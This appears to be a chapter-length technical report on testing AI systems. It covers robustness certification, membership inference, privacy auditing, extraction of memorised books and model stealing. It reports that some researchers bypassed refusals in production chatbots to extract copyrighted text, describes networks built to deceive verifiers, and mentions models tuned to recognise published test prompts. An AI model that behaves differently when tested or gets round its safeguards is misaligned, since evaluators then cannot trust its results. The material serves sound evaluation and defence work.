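Fixed sets are still useful for the repeat tests that Zhou recommends after every update. ETSI adds the condition that the system must not recognise the test examples and treat them differently from normal inputs. A company can check for this by keeping some examples secret and comparing the results. If the assistant refuses 99 per cent of the published prompts but only 80 per cent of secret ones of similar difficulty, its developers have probably tuned it to the published list.

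## What can be proved about a model's behaviour, and at what cost?

Certified robustness means a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit alters the model's decision. The proof covers even changes that no attack would have tried, so it can remove the doubt that remains when every attack fails.

### Local and global robustness

A model is locally robust at one picture if no change of up to ε alters its decision, so every picture needs its own proof. For the door, a tester could take a picture of a stranger whom the matcher rejects and try to prove that the score stays below 0.80 however the attacker changes each pixel by up to ε.

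ETSI defines global robustness, which concerns all pictures at once, as a limit on how far the output may move when the input changes slightly. The definition does not require every decision to stay the same, because a model with two possible answers has to switch between them somewhere, and a small change can always alter the decision for pictures next to that boundary. For the matcher, the requirement might be that changing each pixel by 1/255 never moves the score by more than 0.05 (illustrative figures). ETSI warns that this can be infeasible to compute for large networks, and most published results are local.

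Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof succeeds. It can only be too low, since a picture without a proof may still be safe. Accuracy under attack can only be too high. So, on a given test set:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy consists of pictures that no attack has caused the network to misclassify but that nobody has proved safe. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that a network on CIFAR-100 kept 36.4 per cent accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255, but proofs succeeded for only 1.8 per cent of pictures. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere between the two. Making some of the network's units linear, so that it was easier to analyse, raised the proved figure to 25.5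 per cent. Accuracy under attack fell to 32.1 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 53.3 to 43.5 per cent. The second network may or may not be more robust than the first, but its true robust accuracy is known to within a much narrower range.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. For the earlier model with 784 weights, the constant is 39.2, so a score of 2 cannot reach zero until the perturbation size ε reaches about 0.051. The attack succeeded at exactly that size, so there is no gap between the proved limit and the attack result.

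Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the method for deep networks with changes measured in L2:

1. For each layer, find the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference.
2. Multiply these factors to get K, an upper limit for the whole network.
3. Run the picture through the network and subtract the runner-up's score from the winning score. The result is the margin.
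4. Divide the margin by √2 × K. No change smaller than this radius can alter the decision. (The √2 is there because the winning score can fall while the runner-up's rises.)

Once K is known, each proof takes a single run of the model. But K is usually far too high, because a difference that one layer magnifies may shrink in the next. For illustration, if ten layers each have a factor of 2, multiplying them gives a K of 1,024. If the whole model's true factor is 50, the certified radius is about 20 times too small. Developers therefore build networks in which no layer magnifies differences, and train them to produce large margins. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this with image models of up to two billion parameters.

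ETSI suggests the global Lipschitz constant as a possible criterion for when to stop testing, because a smaller constant generally means a more robust network. The constant is a poor criterion without the margins between the model's scores, because dividing every score by ten makes the constant ten times smaller without changing any decision.

ETSI also lists the CLEVER score, which it describes as a lower bound on the change needed to alter a decision. As described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), CLEVER samples random points around a picture, measures how steeply the model's scores change at each, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by that slope. The sample can miss a steep spot, which makes the CLEVER score too high.

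Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The rounding in the door's cropping code that defeated PGD would also make CLEVER greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by treating such steps as smooth, as attackers do. That deals with a known rounding step, but the score is still an estimate from a sample. A test report should therefore list CLEVER with the attack results, not with the proofs.

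### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Other verifiers follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a toy network might have one input d, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Two units use the ReLU operation, common in image networks, to compute a = max(0, d) and b = max(0, −d). The score is 1.5 − a − b, and the decision changes if the score falls below zero.

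1. **Propagate the bounds.** Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This proves nothing.
2. **Branch.** The bound is too pessimistic because a and b can never both be 1. The verifier splits the problem into d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0.
3. **Bound each branch.** In the first branch b is 0, so the score is at least 0.5. In the second a is 0, with the same result. The decision cannot change.

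Better verifiers replace the fixed ranges with straight-line limits. Here a is at most (1 + d)/2 and b is at most (1 − d)/2, so their sum never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds without a split. Large networks often still need splits, and each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so thirty such units could produce more than a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

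### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it treats the classifier as a black box and takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the copies. The most frequent answer is the decision.
3. Use the counts to compute p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer. (A later section explains such bounds.)
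4. Compute the certified radius in L2.

The formula, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An attacker who shifts the picture by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies too. In the worst case, the leading answer's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R.

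With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If the true probability were below 0.99, the chance of 690 copies all agreeing would be less than 0.99⁶⁹⁰, or about 0.001. So about 690 unanimous copies support p = 0.99 at 99.9 per cent confidence. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about four million unanimous copies. Adding more noise enlarges the radius with far fewer copies, but the model then has to recognise faces in much noisier pictures.

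The guarantee is also only probabilistic. At 99.9 per cent confidence per picture, a tester who certifies 1,000 pictures should allow for about one false certificate. The guarantee applies to the vote, so the door would have to classify many noisy copies of every visitor's picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold.

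### What verifiers can solve today

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs mainly on a graphics processor.

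Nearly a third of the problems involved tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those problems, the winner's share is 91 per cent. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Problem set | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
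| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 keep the class | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the class | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained to be provable | not listed | Changes of 1/255 to 8/255 keep the class | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
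| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels keep the class | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only difficulty, since the vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16. Finding a counterexample also counts as solving a problem. On a set of traffic-sign networks, the winner found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems and proved none safe. The shares of problems solved are not certified accuracies, because the designers of several sets had removed easy pictures or deliberately included hard ones.

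### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Ladner and colleagues also give results for the networks trained to be provable, using 10,000 test pictures for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent at 2/255, and the verifier timed out on another 6.6 per cent of pictures, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. A wider version had 60.3 per cent certified and 14.3 per cent undecided, so its range is 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust. Across all six networks, the timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing.

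The next table compares certified results with RobustBench's best results under attack. The first certified figure comes from Ladner and colleagues and the others from Hu and colleagues. "Clean" means the same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Data set | Certified accuracy | Clean | Accuracy under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.5% (L∞, 8/255) | 57.2% | 73.7% (L∞, 8/255) | 93.7% |
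| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% (L2, 0.42) | 92.7% | 85.0% (L2, 0.5) | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.3% (L2, 0.42) | 63.6% | 42.7% (L∞, 8/255) | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 22.4% (L2, 1) | 41.0% | 59.7% (L∞, 4/255) | 78.6% |

Only the two CIFAR-10 rows allow a fairly direct comparison, because the others mix norms. The certified and attacked models also differ, so the table does not show the gap for any one model. It does show how much accuracy a buyer would give up for a proof. At 8/255, the certified model misclassifies 43 per cent of ordinary pictures, and a matcher with that error rate would be useless at the door, whatever anyone had proved about it. In the second row the loss of accuracy is small, but the proof covers only small changes. An L2 budget of 0.42, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, is about two brightness steps per colour value.

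### Does a proof settle the matter?

A proof can establish how a network, treated as a mathematical formula, behaves on one picture under one kind of change. No future attack can overturn a correct proof, and no attack test can offer that assurance, but the door's security also depends on much that the proof does not cover.

A certified accuracy describes only the test pictures, not those of future visitors. Lipschitz bounds help because they need little enough computation to be calculated for each visitor, so the door system could call a guard whenever the certified radius is small. But Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows a decision to be stable, not correct. If the matcher misidentifies a stranger as an employee with high confidence, that decision may still get a large certified radius.

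The changes these proofs allow are also usually tiny. An intruder wearing printed spectacle frames changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255. Researchers can prove results for more realistic changes, but so far only within narrow limits. One VNN-COMP problem set covers camera movements, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

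Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round after every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, and adding the same numbers in another order can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to deliver a matcher that passes laboratory verification but works incorrectly once installed at the door.

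*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding affects certificates. For three normally trained networks, a search found no ordinary test picture with a false certificate at the usual radius. Murray then added a huge constant in one layer of each network and subtracted it in the next, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies rounding errors. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 370 of its certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false. Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly when the supplier may be dishonest. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding and takes only milliseconds per picture, but it covers only fairly simple networks.

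Verifiers also have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that rounded a toy network's Lipschitz constant to zero and then certified every input against changes of any size. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the designers of that problem set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the company should use a second verifier for important results and still test the installed matcher with attacks on the door's own hardware.

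### How far proofs reach for large language models

There are too many possible texts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only for sets of texts with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as a formal grammar.

The methods for images also transfer badly to language models. Standard attention, the mechanism by which these models relate words to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most language models are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of ordinary image networks. The two-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues don't use attention.

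Deterministic proofs currently cover small pieces of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about attention on one input still hold for all inputs close to it. The proofs cover individual early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, on a handful of text samples, so they don't establish what a current model will write.

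Smoothing needs a substitute for random noise when the input is text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly masks parts of the text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so a company could use it with a model it rents. Guarantees of this type generally hold only if the attacker changes a limited part of the text, so they would not cover someone who asks the company's building assistant for the same secret in entirely new words.

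A more modest option is to verify a small filter in front of the language model, as in the sentence-classification problems at VNN-COMP. In those problems, a language model converts each sentence and several rewordings into lists of numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in a box around those lists. The company could train such a filter to recognise questions about who entered the server room. The proof would cover the small network but not the language model that produces the numbers, and a phrasing nobody thought of might fall outside the box.

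## How is leakage of training data and of the model itself measured?

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A face matcher at a company's entrance can be vulnerable to this even if it makes the right decision about every visitor, and an outsider could use it to learn who works there. For a model trained on a cancer clinic's patients, membership inference would disclose a diagnosis. Other attacks recover the training data or copy the model.

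### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a low loss suggests that a record was among them. The simplest attack sets one threshold and treats every record with a lower loss as a member of the training set. This works badly because easy records, such as a sharp frontal portrait, may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

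Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, judge each record separately. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) tests which of two hypotheses better explains the model's output, that the record was in the training data or that it was not:

1. Train many reference models of the same kind as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of records. About half of the models will have trained on any given record.
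2. For the record in question, note each reference model's confidence p in the right answer and convert it to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
4. Query the target model. Divide the height of the first curve at the target's value by the height of the second. A large ratio points to a member.

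Suppose the target is 98 per cent confident, which converts to 3.9 (all figures are illustrative). If the models trained with the record average 4 and those trained without it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 6. For an easy portrait, the two averages might be 4 and 3.9. The ratio is then about 1, so the same confidence does not indicate whether the record was in the training data.

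By a classical theorem, a test based on the true likelihood ratio finds at least as many members as any other test at the same false-alarm rate. LiRA only estimates that ratio, from the loss alone. It also takes a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for each of their small-image data sets, at about six minutes per model, or 26 hours per data set. The same reference models can be reused for every record in the pool.

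The door's matcher outputs a similarity score instead of a confidence score. Testers could apply the same method to the similarity between two pictures of the same person, which training increases.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of the users in a database with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has an average accuracy of 50.05 per cent. A second attack that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about every user has the same average accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm.

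Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members). On CIFAR-10, this changes the order of the attacks:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
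| An earlier attack that targets only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss threshold gets its accuracy from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues found that the 1 per cent of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. Of the 1 per cent with the lowest loss, only 48 per cent were members, slightly worse than random guessing.

A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, so testers need many thousands of non-members to measure it properly. The ratio of the loss on test data to the loss on training data is an indicator that is much easier to compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that this ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success. The ratio is probably most useful for monitoring successive versions of one model. Carlini and colleagues found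 their CIFAR-10 models easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their ImageNet models, even though the CIFAR-10 models did much better on unseen images.

### Differential privacy and the audit bound

An attack shows how much a model leaks to that attack. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn. It is a property of a training procedure that involves chance. If someone trains a model once with a person's data and once without, every possible result must be nearly as likely in one case as in the other:

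P(result in S, with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the data) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. S is any set of possible results, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget also written ε. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can move the parameters in a training step and adding random noise.

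Since S can be any set, testers can choose all the results for which their attack answers "member". With the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR). Without the data, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

With δ = 0, a true-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent imply that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If a supplier claims to have proved that ε is at most 2, either the proof or the software seems to be wrong.

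But both rates are estimates. Suppose they come from 1,000 training runs with the record and 1,000 without. The false-positive rate is then based on a single false alarm. At 95 per cent confidence, the runs show only that ε is at least 1.9, which is not enough to refute the supplier's claim.

### Auditing from a single training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes how to check a privacy claim by training a model only once, which matters because few companies can train a model 2,000 times for this purpose. The testers prepare many special records, called canaries, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, they score every canary, guess that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and make no guess about the rest.

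If δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1). For example, suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. That accuracy corresponds to an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, and at 95 per cent confidence ε is at least 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. They found a lower bound of 1.8, and the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The gap between the two bounds could mean that the proven bound is looser than necessary or that the audit missed some leakage.

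Later work suggests that the audit missed much of the leakage. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, compared three ways of auditing a CIFAR-10 model with a proved leakage limit of 8. The 2023 method found about 3.3, a method that uses the whole trade-off between true and false positives found 4.7, and their own method found 6.7. Their method adds up each canary's effect over all training steps and compares the distributions of these sums for included and excluded canaries, whereas earlier methods reduced each canary to a yes-or-no guess. It assumes that the sums follow bell curves and requires testers to observe every training step.

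A buyer rarely has that access. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) deals with the harder case where testers can add training records but see only the finished model.

Some leaks will escape any audit of this kind. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate this with three toy procedures that offer no differential privacy at all:

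- One publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor learns everything about that record but has to guess about the others.
- One very occasionally publishes the whole database. A single run will probably miss this.
- One publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Anybody who knows all the other entries can work out the last, but the auditor doesn't know them.

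In all three cases, even the best one-run auditor does little or no better than chance. Keinan and colleagues consider the third problem, interference between records, the main obstacle to auditing real training procedures.

### Membership inference on language models

Attacks that use reference models are difficult to run on large language models, because training even one reference model can be prohibitively expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 of them per attack. They mostly report ROC-AUC, also TrojAI's main score, which here measures how well the attack ranks members of the training data above non-members.

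When each model saw its training text once, and the amount of text was matched to the model's size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The attack was stronger on a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass on about a million texts, far fewer than the matched amount, with an AUC of 0.753. Repeating text also made it stronger. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training text, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much text. The attack's predictions about individual texts could flip with the random seed.

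Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with much weaker attacks. Many of them had used texts from before the model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members, so the attacks may have been detecting the age of the text. One benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles, without access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

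Wang and colleagues tested models partway through training to avoid comparing training and non-training texts from different distributions. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the texts used before and after that point came from the same distribution. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters distinguished the two sets with AUCs no better than chance. The study left out LiRA because it required too much compute.

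*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) obtained somewhat better results with 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

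Model size and the kinds of text may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Another possible cause is that Shi and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, which could leave the remaining non-members with fewer common phrases. A classifier given only the words could not tell their members from their non-members, but that check may miss some differences.

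Testers of the door need the same check. If the members' photographs come from an old camera and the non-members' from a new one, a classifier could tell them apart without querying the matcher. The testers should train such a classifier first, and fix the data if it succeeds.

### How much memorised text can be recovered?

A language model may also repeat its training text. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from that text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. But a model can also complete a passage because the passage is predictable.

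In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cut-off. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, was 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

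Their test calculates how likely the model is to produce a passage and compares this with the probabilities for control passages it never trained on. With 999 controls, a passage that the model is more likely to produce than any of them has a p-value of 1 in 1,000. The p-value is valid only if the controls are like the passage in every other way. The later Wikipedia articles differ in date, which is WikiMIA's weakness on a smaller scale. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is always a best effort.

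Testers who plant their own canaries can get nearly perfect controls. If the company fine-tunes its building assistant on staff emails, the testers can put an invented door code into one email and keep 999 other codes from the same random generator out of the data. If the model then assigns the highest probability of the 1,000 to the planted code, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Memorised text may still be practically impossible to recover. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public parameters, had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. An attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. Extracting some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe at a thousand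 queries a second. Other books are easier to recover, and the paper describes reconstructing a highly memorised one from a single opening prompt.

Deployed models have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

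| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries | Did the researchers have to bypass a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The table shows the most striking results. Most runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, although Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and every attempt failed at the first step. All four models now have successors, and these figures are only weak evidence about the newer models.

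Hayes and colleagues found no connection between how exposed a text is to membership inference and how easily it can be extracted, so testers have to measure the two kinds of leak separately. Of the 1,000 texts that the membership inference attack LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it. But an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

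### Model inversion

Model inversion recovers the general features of a class in the training data rather than an individual example. In face recognition, a class can be one person, so these features may amount to a portrait of that person. An attacker who can read the door system's similarity scores could adjust a picture until it scores highly against one employee's stored list, and the resulting picture might resemble that employee.

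Meaningless noise can also get a high score from the matcher, so a high score alone doesn't prove a leak. Testers could ask people who have never seen the picture to pick the employee from a line-up of ten. If they are right much more than one time in ten, the picture reveals something about the employee's face.

### Model extraction

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and trains a substitute model on these pairs. Testers do the same within a fixed number of queries, then measure agreement, which is the share of new inputs on which the substitute and the original give the same output.

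A copy's agreement with the original model differs from its accuracy. If both models are 95 per cent accurate but never make mistakes on the same input, they agree on only 90 per cent of inputs. A rival who wants a working product needs an accurate copy, while an intruder who wants to practise evasion in private needs one that makes the same mistakes as the original. Testers should therefore also check how many attacks developed on the copy work on the real matcher.

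Agreement also depends on the choice of inputs. Most random pairs of faces show different people, so a program that rejects every pair would agree with the matcher almost all the time. Testers should report agreement separately for pairs of the same person, pairs of different people, and pairs that score close to the threshold. They also need a baseline, such as a matcher trained without any queries to the original. If that matcher agrees with the original on 95 per cent of difficult pairs and the copy agrees on 97 per cent (illustrative figures), the queries have gained the attacker very little.

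The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model depends heavily on what the interface returns. The earlier model with 784 weights adds a constant to a weighted sum of the pixels. If it returns its exact score, an all-black picture reveals the constant, and a picture with one white pixel reveals that pixel's weight once the attacker subtracts the constant. The attacker can therefore copy the whole model with 785 queries. If the model returns only "match" or "no match", the attacker has to find the point where the answer changes by repeatedly halving an interval. This takes about 20 queries per weight, or roughly 16,000 in total, and still leaves the overall scale of the weights unknown.

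No such simple method exists for deep networks, but parts of them can be almost as easy to extract. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, an attacker who has collected h sufficiently different lists of scores can construct every further list from them. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the lists needed to reach that point, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

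The attack did not recover the other layers, so its results were not enough to run a copy of these models. But it showed that an ordinary paid interface can reveal exact parameters. Interfaces have since become more restrictive, and Ahmed and colleagues note that users of deployed models in 2025 typically could not see token scores. Hiding the scores makes calculating parameters much harder, but a rival can still train a substitute on the written answers. A current test should therefore cover both parameter recovery and substitute training, and plot agreement with the original model against the number of queries and their price.

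### When the tests find no leak

A failed leakage attack, like a failed evasion attack, is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues found that starting from other chapters could extract different memorised text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats successful extraction as evidence of memorisation, but not failure as evidence against it.

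If an attack identifies none of 1,000 randomly chosen training records, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true-positive rate on similar records is below 0.3 per cent. This result applies only to that attack and to typical records. Unusual records often affect a model more, so testers should also try the attack on these, such as the record of an employee with a facial tattoo.

Testers should also check that the attack can succeed at all. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated training on the same text made members easier to identify. Testers can therefore train a second model repeatedly on the same records and attack it. If the attack fails on that model too, the test was probably too weak to find a leak.

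Only a proof can set an upper limit on leakage, and that limit depends on ε. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can identify more than 0.27 per cent of members. With ε = 8, the same formula gives a limit of 298 per cent, so the proof rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. A company whose supplier offers a proof with ε = 8 still needs attacks to find out how much the model leaks.

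## When has a model been tested enough?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and proofs cover only small changes to particular inputs, so testers need another way to decide when to stop. For ordinary software, they often use a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of the software a set of tests has exercised.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. The badge reader's line for expired cards runs only if somebody tries an expired card, so low coverage shows that a test is missing. The matcher's model has hardly any lines that run only for certain inputs. Its code multiplies and adds the same parameters for every photograph, so a single one can run all of it. Because the learned behaviour is in the parameters, full code coverage gives almost no information about how well that behaviour has been tested.

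*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a criterion for the network itself. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into one output, called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. Take a network of four neurons, three test pictures and a threshold of 0.25 (all figures illustrative):

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
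|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Picture A activates only neuron 1, so coverage is 25 per cent. Picture B adds neuron 3 and picture C adds neuron 2, which brings coverage to 75 per cent. None of the three activates neuron 4, so the testers would look for a picture that does.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* gives a different formula, in which a neuron counts as covered only if every test input activates it. Only neuron 1 would then count, and a fourth picture that didn't activate it would reduce coverage to zero. The formula is almost certainly a mistake, because more testing could never increase coverage.

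High neuron coverage is harder to reach than high code coverage. *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent on three models that read handwritten digits.

A stricter version, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If all four ranges run from 0 to 1 and k is 5, the three pictures together reach two sections for each of neurons 1, 2 and 3 and one for neuron 4, which is 7 of 20 sections, or 35 per cent. ETSI compares these sections to the groups that testers of ordinary software divide inputs into, but notes that the sections have no meaning; nobody can say, for example, what sort of face puts neuron 3 between 0.4 and 0.6.

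Surprise adequacy measures how unlike the training data a test input is, judged by the activations it causes. ETSI describes two versions:

- The likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates how densely the training examples' activations cluster around those of the new input, and takes minus the logarithm of that density. The rarer the activations, the higher the score.
- The distance-based version (DSA) divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by a distance to the nearest example of another class.

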